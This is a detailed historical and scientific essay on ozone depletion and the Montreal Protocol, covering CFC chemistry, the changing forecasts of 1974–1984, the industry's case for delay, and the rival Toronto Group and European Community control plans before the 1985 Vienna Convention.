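# The Montreal Protocol: how states acted on predicted ozone loss, and how closely AI fits the case

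## The ozone layer, CFCs and the treaties in outline

The Montreal Protocol on Substances that Deplete the Ozone Layer is an international treaty that limits the manufacture and use of chemicals that destroy ozone in the upper atmosphere. Governments adopted it on 16 September 1987, two and a half years after a more general agreement, the Vienna Convention for the Protection of the Ozone Layer. It mainly targeted chlorofluorocarbons (CFCs), stable industrial chemicals made of chlorine, fluorine and carbon that were used in spray cans, refrigerators and foams, and as solvents. It also covered halons, related chemicals containing bromine that were used to put out fires. Both treaties now have 198 parties, according to *Healing the Ozone Layer Through Diplomacy*, a policy brief from the International Institute for Sustainable Development (IISD).

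The treaty is known as the case in which states acted on a scientific forecast. Richard Benedick, who led the American negotiators, told the American Physical Society in 2001 that it showed governments could take "difficult and foresighted actions" on imperfect knowledge. People who want international rules for artificial intelligence cite it for the same reason. Whether states did act on a forecast depends on some atmospheric science and on the order in which a few events happened.

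### What the ozone layer does

Ozone is a molecule of three oxygen atoms, where ordinary oxygen has two. It makes up about three in every ten million molecules of the atmosphere. About 90 per cent of it lies in the stratosphere, roughly 10 to 50 kilometres up, and forms the ozone layer. The treaties do not cover ozone near the ground, which is a pollutant that irritates lungs and cuts crop yields.

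The ozone layer matters because it absorbs ultraviolet sunlight. *Why do we care about atmospheric ozone?*, from NOAA, the US government's ocean and atmosphere agency, divides that light into three bands. UV-C, at 100 to 280 nanometres, does the most damage to living things, but the layer absorbs all of it. UV-A, at 315 to 400 nanometres, passes through almost freely whether the layer is thick or thin. The layer absorbs most UV-B, at 280 to 315 nanometres, so more of it reaches the ground when the layer thins.

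UV-B raises people's risk of skin cancer and cataracts and suppresses the immune system. It also harms crops and other land plants, single-celled organisms, and aquatic life, including the plankton at the base of marine food chains. According to NOAA, exposure before adulthood and total lifetime exposure both affect a person's risk. Many of the cancers caused by a thinner ozone layer would therefore appear decades after the thinning, too late for health statistics to serve as a warning.

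### Measuring it

Scientists measure the layer as column ozone, meaning all the ozone above a point on the ground. The British physicist Gordon Dobson built the first instrument for routine use in the 1920s and a better one in the 1930s. NOAA's *How is ozone measured in the atmosphere?* explains that the later instrument compares the strength of sunlight at two ultraviolet wavelengths, one that ozone absorbs strongly and one that it absorbs weakly. More ozone overhead weakens the first relative to the second. Haze dims both by a similar fraction, so a change in their ratio comes mostly from ozone.

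Scientists measure the total ozone above a given place in Dobson units. One hundred units correspond to a layer of pure ozone one millimetre thick at ground-level temperature and pressure. The global average is about 300 units, or three millimetres, and normal values range from 200 to 500. Scientists measured 105 units at the South Pole on 17 October 2026, during the yearly thinning over Antarctica known as the ozone hole (NOAA, 2026).

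Column ozone normally varies widely, and this shaped the argument over CFCs. It is lowest at the equator and higher towards the poles, and it also varies from day to day, with the seasons and with the solar cycle. Over periods shorter than a year, the largest cause of variation is air movement in the lower stratosphere, according to Steinbrecht, Weber and colleagues (2026), in *Stratospheric Ozone*. A loss of a few per cent, spread over decades, is hard to detect against this variation. The record was also short, because the worldwide network of ground stations dates only from 1957. When the first warnings about CFCs appeared in 1974, scientists had 17 years of global data to set them against. Satellites later added nearly complete daily coverage.

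### Why industry liked CFCs, and why they last

Chemists developed CFCs in the 1920s to replace refrigerants that could catch fire or poison people. CFCs were not flammable or toxic, did not corrode metal, and were easy and cheap to make. Benedick recalled that they had seemed "the perfect chemicals". By the mid-1970s manufacturers used them to cool refrigerators and air conditioners, propel the spray from aerosol cans, clean electronic components, and make foam for seat cushions and insulation. During the 1980s firms found further uses for them in thousands of products, in industries as different as aerospace and pharmaceuticals, which gave more companies a reason to resist controls.

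CFCs were much easier to give up in spray cans than in refrigeration and electronics, which had no ready alternative. American shoppers turned against CFC spray cans so quickly between 1976 and 1978 that the domestic market collapsed before the government had imposed any regulations. Negotiators spent years on the difference between aerosol and non-aerosol uses.

The stability that made CFCs safe to handle is also why they damage the ozone layer. NOAA's *How do emissions of halogen source gases lead to stratospheric ozone depletion?* explains that they react with almost nothing in the lower atmosphere and barely dissolve in rain, so they accumulate there until slow air currents carry them up to the stratosphere. Ultraviolet light there breaks them apart and frees chlorine, and a single chlorine atom can destroy more than 100,000 ozone molecules.

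CFCs survive for decades, long enough to spread through the whole atmosphere. A kilogram released in Osaka therefore does much the same harm to the ozone over Chile as a kilogram released in Santiago. A country that cuts its own emissions pays the full cost of the cuts but shares the benefit with every other country. A unilateral ban could slow the damage, but it could not stop it while other countries kept releasing CFCs.

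The long life of CFCs also makes the damage slow to reverse. If a gas has an average lifetime of 50 years, about 2 per cent of what is in the air disappears each year. If the world holds its emissions constant, the amount in the air keeps growing until the yearly loss equals the yearly release. At that point, which scientists call the steady state, the air contains 50 years' worth of emissions. Starting from clean air, it takes about 35 years to get halfway to the steady state. If all emissions then stop, half of the gas is still there 35 years later. A freeze on emissions can therefore leave the amount in the air rising for a long time, and a government that waits for visible damage before acting will face decades more of it.

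The record since 1987 fits this picture. According to the Ozone Secretariat, the UN office that serves the treaties, parties have now phased out 99.5 per cent of ozone-depleting substances. Yet the amount of halon-1301 in the air rose by 19 per cent between 1999 and 2020. NOAA's *Twenty Questions* (2022) attributes the rise to small continuing releases and the gas's long lifetime. If present policies hold, ozone should return to its 1980 level by around 2066 over Antarctica, 2045 over the Arctic and 2040 elsewhere, according to *Small and short-lived 2025 ozone hole confirms long-term recovery trend*, from the UN's World Meteorological Organization (WMO). Those dates come from the 2022 scientific assessment, and the full report of the next assessment is due at the end of 2026.

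### Prediction, detection and attribution

Arguments about the Montreal Protocol often go wrong by running together three kinds of scientific knowledge.

A prediction is an estimate of future ozone loss that scientists calculate from chemistry and assumptions about emissions. For example, they might predict that the ozone layer will be several per cent thinner in a century if the world goes on releasing CFCs at today's rate. A prediction can change suddenly, even when the atmosphere has not, because a laboratory has measured a reaction more accurately or an economist has revised a growth rate. Ozone predictions changed repeatedly, and Benedick described models that produced different and often contradictory results each time their builders refined them.

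Detection means showing in measurements that ozone has changed by more than its natural variation. WMO (2026) found that the Antarctic ozone hole of 2025 was one of the least severe in over two decades. The hole of 2026 was the seventh-largest in 48 years of monitoring. Someone who looked at only one of those years might conclude that the problem was nearly over, or that the treaty was failing, depending on the year. Detecting a trend takes enough years of measurements for the effects of weather to average out, and instruments stable enough that their own drift isn't mistaken for a change in ozone.

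Attribution means showing what caused a change that has already been measured. Scientists at NOAA and NASA attributed the measured size of the 2026 hole to an unusually powerful polar vortex, the ring of winds that encloses cold air over Antarctica in winter and spring. They also estimated that the hole would have been one to two million square miles larger if ozone-depleting chemicals had still been at their peak level of 2000. Both findings require an estimate of what would have happened under different conditions, which cannot be obtained from a thermometer or a Dobson instrument alone.

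Prediction, detection and proof of cause need not come in that order. From 1974 until 1985, scientists had predicted ozone loss but not detected it. In May 1985 Joseph Farman, Brian Gardiner and Jonathan Shanklin, of the British Antarctic Survey, reported a very large loss over Antarctica that no model had predicted, and nobody could yet prove its cause. Over the middle latitudes, where most people live, loss was still only a prediction in 1987. Benedick noted that measurements showed neither the expected depletion there nor any of the expected harm.

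### Conventions, protocols and dates

The treaties came in two stages because governments chose to start with a framework convention, which sets general duties and procedures and leaves binding limits to later agreements called protocols. A government can join such a convention without promising to cut anything. In the Vienna Convention, states agreed to cooperate on research, monitor the ozone layer and exchange information, but they set no limits on CFCs. This disappointed many who had wanted controls, though supporters could answer that the convention gave governments a standing forum and a procedure for adding limits later.

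A protocol is a treaty in its own right. Governments first adopt the text, and each must then ratify it, or formally consent to be bound. The treaty enters into force, or takes legal effect, once enough of them have ratified it. Governments adopted the Montreal Protocol in September 1987, and it entered into force in January 1989. The 1987 date is the better guide to what negotiators knew when they settled the terms. The parties have since changed the treaty many times, and its list of controlled substances has grown from 8 to more than 90, so people who praise the Protocol's achievements are often praising obligations that nobody had accepted in 1987.

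Governments began acting to protect the ozone layer years before anyone reported a hole in it. American and Scandinavian restrictions on CFC spray cans date from the late 1970s, the UN's first plan of action on ozone from 1977, and the decision to draft a convention from 1981. Popular histories tend to say instead that scientists found a hole, the public took fright, and governments then acted. The IISD brief gives roughly this account and lists the spray-can restrictions among the responses to the hole, even though its own correct dates for the UN plan and the decision to draft a convention contradict that order.

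The table lists the main events alongside the state of the evidence. People most often mix up the order of the entries for 22 March 1985, May 1985 and 16 September 1987.

| Date | Event | Evidence at that point |
|---|---|---|
| June 1974 | Mario Molina and Sherwood Rowland, chemists at the University of California, Irvine, publish the warning that CFCs will destroy stratospheric ozone | Prediction only |
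| 1977 | The UN Environment Programme adopts a World Plan of Action on the Ozone Layer, for research and monitoring | Prediction only |
| 1981 | The same body decides to have a framework convention drafted | Prediction only |
| 22 March 1985 | Governments adopt the Vienna Convention, with no limits on CFCs | Prediction only; the ozone hole is still unpublished |
| May 1985 | Farman, Gardiner and Shanklin publish the Antarctic ozone hole | Antarctic loss detected, cause unproven |
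| 16 September 1987 | Governments adopt the Montreal Protocol, with binding cuts in CFCs | Antarctic loss detected, cause unproven; global loss predicted but undetected |
| March 1988 | Scientists announce proof that CFCs are implicated in the hole, by Benedick's dating | Antarctic loss attributed |
| January 1989 | The Protocol enters into force | As in March 1988 |
| 1990 | In London, parties strengthen the controls on CFCs and add further chemicals | Cause of the Antarctic loss established |
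| October 2016 | In Kigali, parties agree to reduce hydrofluorocarbons, substitutes that spare the ozone layer but warm the climate | The concern is now warming as well as ozone |
| November 2026 | Parties meet again in Kigali and agree $695 million for 2027–2029 to help developing countries comply | A large hole in 2026; long-term recovery on track |

The dates in the right-hand column show that governments agreed to cut CFCs before they had proof. They don't show that governments acted on prediction alone, because the ozone hole was reported between the convention and the Protocol, and every delegation in Montreal had heard of it. The dates also don't show how much a government gave up by signing. A promise to do research requires little of a government, and so does a limit set above what its country's factories already produce. Whether states regulated on the strength of a forecast depends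 on what governments knew on each date and what they committed themselves to do, which the documents of the period can show.

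## 1974–1984: the forecast of ozone loss and why it kept changing

Rowland and Molina, the two chemists who gave the warning of June 1974, were new to atmospheric science. Rowland had worked on radioactivity and Molina on laser chemistry. In 1972 Rowland learned that the British scientist James Lovelock had found CFC-11, one of the two main CFCs, in every air sample from a voyage between England and Antarctica. CFC-11 has no known natural source, and the air held roughly as much of it as factories had ever made. The next question was what finally happens to such a molecule, and Rowland (2006), in *Stratospheric ozone depletion*, described it as a purely chemical one.

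### The argument of 1974

Molina and Rowland first considered the processes that usually remove chemicals from the lower atmosphere. Sunlight splits coloured gases such as chlorine within about an hour. Rain washes out soluble gases such as hydrogen chloride within months. Hydroxyl (OH), a highly reactive fragment of the water molecule, reacts with almost anything that has a carbon-hydrogen bond. None of these processes removes CFCs effectively, because CFCs are transparent to the sunlight that reaches the lower atmosphere, barely dissolve in water, and contain no hydrogen.

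Molina and Rowland used production records and measured concentrations to limit how quickly any unknown process could be destroying CFCs. If something were removing CFCs quickly, the air would hold far less than the world had produced. The data already implied lifetimes of more than 10 years for CFC-11 and more than 30 for CFC-12, so much of them would reach the stratosphere even if such a process were found.

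At around 30 kilometres, with more than 98 per cent of the atmosphere below them, CFC molecules meet ultraviolet light that oxygen and ozone absorb before it gets any lower. The light breaks off a chlorine atom, which then takes part in two reactions:

Cl + O₃ → ClO + O₂

ClO + O → Cl + O₂

Their sum is:

O₃ + O → 2 O₂

The second reaction releases the chlorine atom used in the first, so the chlorine is a catalyst and can repeat the cycle. Each cycle removes an ozone molecule and a free oxygen atom that would otherwise have formed another ozone molecule.

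Other reactions interrupt this cycle. A chlorine atom is about a thousand times more likely to react with ozone than with methane, but when it reacts with methane it forms hydrogen chloride, which does not destroy ozone. If the chlorine stayed in that form, each atom would destroy only about a thousand ozone molecules. However, hydroxyl breaks up hydrogen chloride and frees the chlorine to destroy ozone again. Chemists call compounds that store chlorine temporarily "reservoirs". The destruction stops permanently only when air carries the chlorine back down and rain removes it.

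While studying rocket exhaust, Richard Stolarski and Ralph Cicerone at the University of Michigan had proposed in 1973 that chlorine could destroy ozone in this way. According to Benedick's *The Case of the Montreal Protocol* (2005), scientists then believed that the stratosphere held very little free chlorine. Molina and Rowland had found a large source of it.

To estimate how much ozone would be lost, Molina and Rowland compared chlorine with nitric oxide, which destroys ozone through a similar cycle and which chemists had been studying because of plans for supersonic airliners. If the world kept producing CFCs at the 1972 rate, the CFCs would eventually release about 50 million chlorine atoms a second above each square centimetre of the Earth's surface. Natural sources supply nitric oxide at a rate of the same order, and an earlier study had estimated that aircraft adding 50 million molecules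 of it a second over the same area would thin the ozone column by 6 per cent. The slower step of the cycle is also six times faster with chlorine than with nitrogen. The 1974 paper gave no percentage for the loss from CFCs, but when Molina and Rowland extended their calculations into the twenty-first century, with emissions held at the 1972 level, they got a loss of 10 per cent or more.

The US government formed a task force of 14 agencies early in 1975, and Rowland testified at congressional hearings that September, according to Capital Chemist.

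### How large a cut would hold CFCs level

Molina and Rowland also predicted that CFC concentrations would climb to between 10 and 30 times their 1974 level even if emissions never rose again. A one-box model, which treats the atmosphere as a single well-mixed container, gives nearly the same answer:

dB/dt = E − B/τ

Here B is the burden (the amount of gas in the air), E is the amount emitted each year, and τ is the gas's average lifetime in years. The left-hand side is the yearly change in the burden, which is zero at the steady state, when B equals E × τ. In 1974 the air held about five years' worth of production, so lifetimes of 40 to 150 years mean a final burden 8 to 30 times that of 1974.

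The same equation gives the cut in emissions needed to stop the rise. In 1986 the air contained 392 parts per trillion of CFC-12, and the concentration was growing by 16.7 parts a year. The best estimate of its lifetime was 111 years. Natural removal therefore took out 392 ÷ 111, or about 3.5 parts a year, so emissions must have been adding about 20.2. Holding the concentration steady meant cutting emissions to 3.5 parts a year, a reduction of about 83 per cent.

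| CFC-12 emissions from 1986 onwards | Concentration after 50 years (parts per trillion) | Eventual concentration |
|---|---|---|
| Frozen at the 1986 rate | about 1,060 | about 2,250 |
| Cut by half | about 660 | about 1,120 |
| Cut by 83 per cent | about 390 | about 390 |
| Stopped | about 250 | zero |

Scientists could only place the lifetime between 67 and 333 years, so the cut needed to stop the build-up was anywhere from 74 to 93 per cent. For CFC-11, with a best estimate of 74 years, it was about 75 per cent. Neither a freeze nor a halving would have stopped the build-up, even at the low end of this range. The calculation uses no ozone chemistry, so it stayed the same while the ozone forecasts rose and fell over the decade.

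### The estimates

Scientists usually expressed the forecast as steady-state depletion, meaning the ozone loss once the amount of CFCs in the air has stopped changing. The figure has no date attached and is useful mainly for comparing sets of chemical assumptions.

The US National Academy of Sciences reviewed the subject several times. In about 1979, *Resources*, the magazine of the research institute Resources for the Future, reported an Academy estimate of 11 to 16 per cent ozone loss and added that skin cancer rates might rise by perhaps half as a result. *The Chlorofluorocarbon Ozone Theory* (1981), which the American industry's trade body, the Chemical Manufacturers Association, submitted to a UN committee, quoted a higher figure from the Academy's 1979 report and compared it with newer results. The European Commission (1980) drew on British models.

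By 1982 the predicted ozone loss was much lower. Cicerone gave a new figure in *Perturbations of the Stratosphere and Ozone Depletion*, an appendix to the National Research Council's *Causes and Effects of Stratospheric Ozone Reduction* (1982), the Academy's next review. The estimate was Cicerone's own, since the Council did not necessarily endorse its appendices. NASA wrote its 1984 assessment, *Present State of Knowledge of the Upper Atmosphere*, for Congress and the environmental regulator.

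| Date | Whose estimate | Steady-state loss of column ozone | Assumptions |
|---|---|---|---|
| About 1974 | Molina and Rowland, as recalled by Rowland | 10% or more | Emissions stay at the 1972 rate |
| 1979 | National Academy of Sciences, as quoted by the Chemical Manufacturers Association | 16.5% | Emissions stay at the mid-1970s rate; no other gas changes |
| 1980 | Three British models, in the European Commission paper | 11%, 13% and 16% | The 13% becomes 6% to 22% under other assumptions about upward mixing |
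| 1981 | Chemical Manufacturers Association | 5–7% | Emissions stay at the mid-1970s rate; no other gas changes |
| 1982 | Cicerone | Perhaps 6% | Emissions stay at the 1975 rate |
| January 1984 | NASA | 3.3–5.5% | Emissions stay at the 1977 rate; 3.6–6.3% if the stratosphere's temperature can respond |

Small differences in the assumed emission rate explain little of this. Most of the fall came from laboratories.

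### What moved them

Revised estimates of hydroxyl were a central reason the forecasts kept changing. Hydroxyl frees chlorine from hydrogen chloride, so a model with more hydroxyl gives a larger ozone loss from CFCs. It also converts nitrogen dioxide into nitric acid, which removes nitrogen from a cycle that destroys ozone, so the same model gives a smaller loss from aircraft exhaust. Nobody had yet measured hydroxyl in the lower stratosphere, so modellers calculated it from the reactions that make and consume it. When chemists remeasured one of those reactions, the forecasts for CFCs and for aircraft tended to move in opposite directions.

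In the late 1970s chemists found that nitric oxide and the radical HO₂ react to produce hydroxyl faster than they had thought, which raised the forecast of ozone loss from CFCs. Between 1979 and 1981 they increased their estimates of the rates of several reactions that use up hydroxyl, including its reactions with nitric acid and hydrogen peroxide. The new rates implied less hydroxyl below 30 kilometres, so more chlorine would stay in compounds that don't destroy ozone. The forecast loss fell from about 10 per cent to about 6 per cent within a year.

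The earliest calculations also left out chlorine nitrate, a compound that ties up chlorine and nitrogen, and adding it lowered the forecast. By 1984 new measurements showed that oxygen absorbed certain ultraviolet wavelengths more weakly than the models assumed. Correcting this lowered one group's forecast of ozone loss from 4.6 to 3.3 per cent.

The column total was so sensitive because it was the difference between two larger changes. NASA's modellers expected CFCs to destroy about half the ozone at 40 kilometres. Lower down, where most of the ozone is, they expected a slight increase, partly because added chlorine would tie up nitrogen oxides that destroy ozone there. Suppose a 300-unit column loses 24 units at the top and gains 12 lower down, for a net loss of 12 units, or 4 per cent. If a new reaction rate halves the gain, the net loss rises by half, to 18 units, or 6 per cent, even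 though the loss at the top is unchanged.

The movement of air added further uncertainty. Most models at the time represented the whole atmosphere as a single vertical column and used one set of numbers for how fast air mixes upwards. The British model in the table shows how much the forecast depended on those numbers.

Other gases made a realistic forecast even harder. Carbon dioxide cools the stratosphere and slows the reactions that destroy ozone. Methane turns active chlorine into hydrogen chloride, and it was increasing by about 1.5 per cent a year for unknown reasons. When NASA's assessors let all the main gases change together, the models showed column ozone increasing over the next few decades. Ozone would decline if methane then stopped rising, but otherwise the decline might never come.

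These results limit what can be called settled by 1984. Every revision of the forecast still predicted that chlorine from CFCs would destroy ozone. Cicerone wrote that the hypothesis had withstood more than seven years of re-examination and that there was no serious doubt about a strong attack on ozone near 40 kilometres. The models also agreed that CFCs would thin the ozone column at steady state if everything else stayed constant. They did not settle whether the column would actually thin in the coming decades, because even the sign of the predicted change depended on methane.

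The quoted ranges understated the uncertainty in the size of the loss. NASA's 3.3 to 5.5 per cent was the spread between models, most of which used the same chemistry, so an error in that chemistry would have shifted them all together. Something similar had just happened when the reaction rates were revised. The Chemical Manufacturers Association correctly pointed out that several of the new rates lay well outside the error ranges in the Academy's 1979 report. The association took this as a reason to distrust a high forecast, though it cast just as much doubt on a low one. Cicerone expected the estimates to keep oscillating.

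The models were weakest at predicting where ozone would disappear. Single-column models did not include latitude, so they could not predict different losses for Antarctica and Brazil. The newer two-dimensional models did include latitude, and they predicted fairly even yearly losses across the globe, with the largest losses in polar winter. All of these models simulated only reactions between gases. Molina and Rowland had noted in 1974 that almost nothing was known about how chlorine behaved on the surfaces of particles. Satellites had since found clouds in the polar stratosphere in winter, but modellers had not yet included the reactions on those clouds that would matter so much over Antarctica.

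### What the instruments showed

As of 1984, measurements had shown no loss of column ozone. NASA cited an analysis of 36 ground stations that found an increase of 0.5 per cent over the 1970s, plus or minus 1.4 percentage points. Satellite data could not give a better estimate, because the ozone instrument on Nimbus 4 had drifted by about 0.5 per cent a year relative to the ground stations. Over a decade, that drift would be as large as the whole predicted steady-state loss.

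The stations had found no trend in ozone, which was evidence against the highest forecasts. The Academy's 1979 figures implied that CFCs had already removed 2.1 per cent of the ozone, a loss that would have been hard to miss. The lower figures of 1981 implied a loss of only 0.5 to 0.8 per cent by 1980, which the stations could not have distinguished from zero. The lack of a trend therefore could not show whether the revised theory was right.

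There was a hint of the predicted pattern higher in the atmosphere. Ground-based estimates of ozone by altitude showed a decline of about 0.3 per cent a year between 38 and 43 kilometres, close to where chlorine should do the most damage. So little ozone lies at that height that the decline barely affected the total amount overhead.

Balloon-borne instruments had also begun to detect chlorine atoms and chlorine monoxide (ClO) in the stratosphere, as the theory required. Below 30 kilometres there was less chlorine monoxide than the older models predicted, and NASA's assessors took this as support for a forecast ozone loss of 3 to 5 per cent rather than 15 to 18 per cent. But the models gave too little present-day ozone above 35 kilometres, where they were supposed to be most reliable.

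### The case for waiting

In the 1970s DuPont, a leading CFC manufacturer, pledged to stop making the chemicals if science showed that they caused harm. The value of that pledge depended on what evidence would be enough, and the Chemical Manufacturers Association gave the industry's view in its 1981 paper. The United States had already banned most CFC spray cans, so the dispute was about whether to restrict CFCs further.

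The association mainly argued that ozone loss could be detected early. Groups at the University of Wisconsin, Princeton and DuPont itself analysed the ground-station records separately, and all found slight, statistically insignificant increases in ozone during the 1970s. They judged they could detect a change of 1 to 2 per cent over a decade. The association called this "an early warning system" and concluded that governments could put off regulation until either the theory supported confident predictions or a significant downward trend appeared.

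The association also argued that calculations combining CFCs with carbon dioxide and aircraft exhaust showed no significant change in ozone until after 2000. It cited early measurements suggesting that CFC-11 might last only half as long as models assumed, perhaps because desert sand was destroying it. It said that experiments on crops in growth chambers exaggerated the damage from UV-B, because conditions there hampered the plants' natural repair. Finally, it argued that people already lived with differences in UV-B between latitudes far greater than any change the models forecast.

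The case for waiting was serious. The forecast had fallen by more than half in two years, and a government that had closed factories because of the earlier forecast of 16.5 per cent would have had to defend that decision. If the loss was going to be about 6 per cent and build up smoothly over a century, a monitoring network that could detect a loss of 1 or 2 per cent would leave time to respond.

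The desert sink turned out to be less important than it had first seemed. Rowland noted in 2006 that the best estimates of CFC lifetimes were still within the ranges he and Molina had calculated three decades earlier, 40 to 60 years for CFC-11 and 75 to 150 years for CFC-12. The early-warning argument already had a visible weakness in 1982, when Cicerone described a calculation that exhaust from ordinary airliners had created enough ozone in the lower atmosphere during the 1970s to raise the total by 1.5 per cent. That increase could have hidden an equal loss in the stratosphere, and 1.5 per cent was about the smallest change that the association's warning system could detect.

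Molina and Rowland had given the scientists' most important reply in 1974, before the industry made its argument. They warned that if anyone ever observed an effect on ozone, it would probably get worse for some time afterwards, because CFCs released near the ground take time to reach the height where they break up. Recovery would then take about as long as the gases last. If the stations had detected a clear downward trend in 1990 and all CFC emissions had stopped the same day, half of the CFC-12 would still have been in the air in 2067, given its lifetime of 111 years.

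## 1977–March 1985: the Toronto Group, the European Community and the Vienna Convention

The forecasts of ozone loss were still changing when the first governments acted on them. By 1980 the United States, Canada, Sweden, Norway and the European Community (EC), the predecessor of the European Union, had restricted CFCs or were preparing to, although nobody had detected any loss of ozone. Their restrictions differed, and when the treaty talks turned to limits on CFCs, each side proposed its own law as the global rule. By March 1985 they had agreed on a convention that set no limits on CFCs.

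### Bans on spray cans and a cap on factories

In 1977 three American agencies proposed banning CFCs from all but essential spray cans. The Consumer Product Safety Commission expected the ban to affect between a third and a half of the 2.4 billion spray cans sold in the country each year. The agencies made the ban final in March 1978. Firms had to stop making CFCs for most sprays that October, stop filling cans with them in December, and stop shipping the cans between states the following April, according to the Environmental Protection Agency's press release *Government Ban on Fluorocarbon Gases in Aerosol Products Begins October 15* (1978). The agencies exempted some inhaled medicines, aircraft maintenance sprays and insecticides, among other products.

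Shoppers' choices accounted for much of the fall in American aerosol use. The amount of CFCs released from spray cans fell from 511 million pounds in 1973 to about 300 million in 1977, before the ban began. EPA's *Protection of Stratospheric Ozone* (1993) credited the ban with a 95 per cent cut in aerosol use, which removed nearly half of all American CFC consumption. The ban caused only part of that cut, but it stopped manufacturers from going back to CFCs once public interest faded. EPA planned to decide in 1979 whether to control refrigerants and other uses, but it imposed no such controls before the Montreal Protocol.

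Sweden began a ban on CFC sprays in June 1979. Canada relied on voluntary reductions while it prepared regulations, and the Netherlands required warning labels. In July 1980 the Parliamentary Assembly of the Council of Europe, which is separate from the EC, welcomed these steps and a similar one by Norway. It added that Western Europe bore a special responsibility as the main producer and consumer of CFCs.

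The EC's environment ministers took a different approach in May 1978, calling for a halt to new CFC production capacity. West Germany then hosted a conference in Munich, where 13 governments recommended a worldwide reduction in CFC releases as a precaution. The Council of the European Communities' *Council Decision of 26 March 1980 concerning chlorofluorocarbons in the environment* (1980) turned these ideas into law. It required member states to prevent their industries from adding capacity to make CFC-11 and CFC-12, and to cut the use of both in spray cans by at least 30 per cent from the 1976 level by the end of 1981.

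Neither part required much change. A cap on production capacity stops companies from building new plant but lets them run existing plant at full output. The spray-can target mostly confirmed a decline that was already under way. According to sales figures in the European Commission's *Chlorofluorocarbons in the environment* (1985), EC aerosol use was 23 per cent below its 1976 level in 1979, the year before the ministers adopted the decision, and 34 per cent below it in 1981. In December 1979 a British minister told Parliament that the EC had no other plans to reduce CFCs, though ministers would look at the matter again by mid-1981 (Hansard, 1979). In 1982 the ministers consolidated the same measures.

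People who cite the ozone case are right that all these governments acted on a forecast alone, but the governments also acted where it was cheapest. Canada's negotiator later said at the treaty talks that substitutes for CFCs in sprays cost even less than CFCs, while those for refrigeration and foam were expensive.

### Two plans for the world

Formal talks on a convention, run by the UN Environment Programme (UNEP), opened in Stockholm in January 1982 with a draft from Finland, Norway and Sweden. The Nordic countries also wanted binding limits on CFCs, and negotiators began to draft a separate protocol for these limits. By October 1984 Canada and the United States had joined the Nordic countries in a common proposal, and its supporters became known as the Toronto Group. UNEP's *Final Report of the Ad-Hoc Working Group of Legal and Technical Experts* (1985) contains both the group's text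 and the EC's rival text.

Under the Toronto plan, each country would choose one of four options. The EC offered a single set of rules.

| Plan | What a country must do | Time allowed | What stays unlimited |
|---|---|---|---|
| Toronto, option 1 | Cut aerosol use by 80% from its peak year | 4 years; 6 for exported sprays | Other uses, production |
| Toronto, option 2 | Ban CFCs in all but essential sprays | 4 years; 6 for exported sprays | Other uses, production |
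| Toronto, option 3 | Cut aerosol use by 70% from its peak year and add no production capacity | 4 years; 6 for exported sprays; cap at once | Other uses, imports |
| Toronto, option 4 | Cut total use by 20% from its peak year | 4 years | Production for export |
| EC | Cut aerosol use by 30% from 1976 and add no capacity for CFC-11 and CFC-12 | 2 years for the cut | Output from existing plant, imports |

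Each side was proposing what it had already done. Option 2 put the American ban into treaty language, and a country that had cut its aerosol use by 95 per cent also more than met option 1. The EC's draft repeated its 1980 decision, including the base year of 1976, so a country in Africa or Latin America would have had to measure its reduction from that year. EC aerosol use in 1984 was 35 per cent below the 1976 level, so the EC could have slightly increased its use of CFCs in sprays and still complied with its own plan.

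Canada's four options were not equivalent, although Canada described them as roughly so. The companies that reported figures produced 21 per cent less in 1983 than in the peak year of 1974. A country whose use had fallen by the same proportion could choose option 4 without making any changes.

The two sides largely agreed about the science. In October 1984 both had heard Robert Watson summarise the latest assessment by UNEP's scientific committee. According to UNEP's *Report of the Working Group on Its Work at the First Part* (1984), he said that if methane, carbon dioxide and nitrous oxide kept rising at current rates, CFC emissions would have to grow by 3 per cent a year until 2050 to reduce ozone by 3.5 per cent. Above a certain level of chlorine, however, the loss would accelerate.

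That last result was new. Nitrogen compounds protect ozone by tying up chlorine, but this protection runs out as the amount of active chlorine approaches the amount of nitrogen oxides. Models predicted ozone losses of more than 10 per cent once chlorine reached 15 to 20 parts per billion, if methane and nitrous oxide stayed constant. If those gases kept rising, CFC production would have to grow by more than 3 per cent a year to reach the threshold. Negotiators called this the "chlorine catastrophe".

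The American delegate argued from this result that waiting for certainty could make the damage irreversible, so countries should cut emissions now. The EC delegate used it to argue that only a limit on long-term growth would help. Each delegate proposed the remedy already in force at home.

### The arithmetic of growth

The EC set out its case on 27 February 1985, three weeks before the Vienna conference, in the European Commission's *Some Observations on the Alternative Control Measures Proposed for Article 2* (1985). The Commission, which proposed and carried out EC policy, called the Toronto plan "a multi-option to disaster". It based its argument on sales by 20 producers in Western Europe, the Americas, Australia and Japan. Between 1976 and 1983, their sales for aerosols fell from 432 to 212 kilotonnes a year, while sales for all other uses rose about 4.5 per cent a year, from 318 to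 433 kilotonnes.

Suppose that aerosol use stays at 212 kilotonnes and the other uses grow by only 3 per cent a year. After *t* years, total output in kilotonnes is:

212 + 433 × 1.03ᵗ

In 2027, when *t* is 44, this comes to about 1,802 kilotonnes, nearly three times the 1983 total of 645. Cutting aerosol use makes little difference. Output would still pass 1,800 kilotonnes in 2032 if the world stopped using CFCs in sprays altogether, only ten years later than if aerosol use returned to its 1976 peak.

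American experience supported the Commission. After the 1978 aerosol ban, firms used more and more CFCs in refrigeration, foams and solvents. By 1985, according to EPA's 1993 account, American CFC consumption was higher than before the first warnings in 1974 and made up 29 per cent of the world total.

The Americans criticised the EC plan just as strongly. EC plants could make 480 kilotonnes of CFC-11 and CFC-12 a year but were running at about 65 per cent of capacity, so the cap allowed output to rise by about half before it limited production. The Commission expected the EC to reach the limit around 2000 if aerosol and export sales stayed level and other uses kept growing at their recent rate. The American delegate objected that irreparable damage might come before the cap had any effect. Once it did, he said, countries would have to make larger cuts and restrict uses that were more essential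 and harder to replace.

The Commission estimated that the EC's capacity to produce CFCs, including idle plant, was 1.55 times its output. It proposed that world capacity could safely exceed current output by the same factor, giving a ceiling of 1,000 kilotonnes, and then argued that this was consistent with the models. The models did suggest that ozone would hardly change unless CFCs grew several-fold, but only if methane kept rising. One delegate pointed out that scientists had just six or seven years of methane data.

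If we assume that non-aerosol uses grow by 3 per cent a year, comparing the two plans shows why both criticisms were sound. In the first case, every country bans CFC sprays at once, which is more than the Toronto Group asked for. In the second, aerosol use stays at 212 kilotonnes and the world total stops rising when it reaches the Commission's ceiling of 1,000 kilotonnes.

| Year | Output with a complete aerosol ban (kilotonnes) | Output with a 1,000-kilotonne ceiling (kilotonnes) |
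|---|---|---|
| 1990 | about 530 | about 740 |
| 2000 | about 720 | about 930 |
| 2010 | about 960 | 1,000 |
| 2020 | about 1,290 | 1,000 |
| 2030 | about 1,740 | 1,000 |

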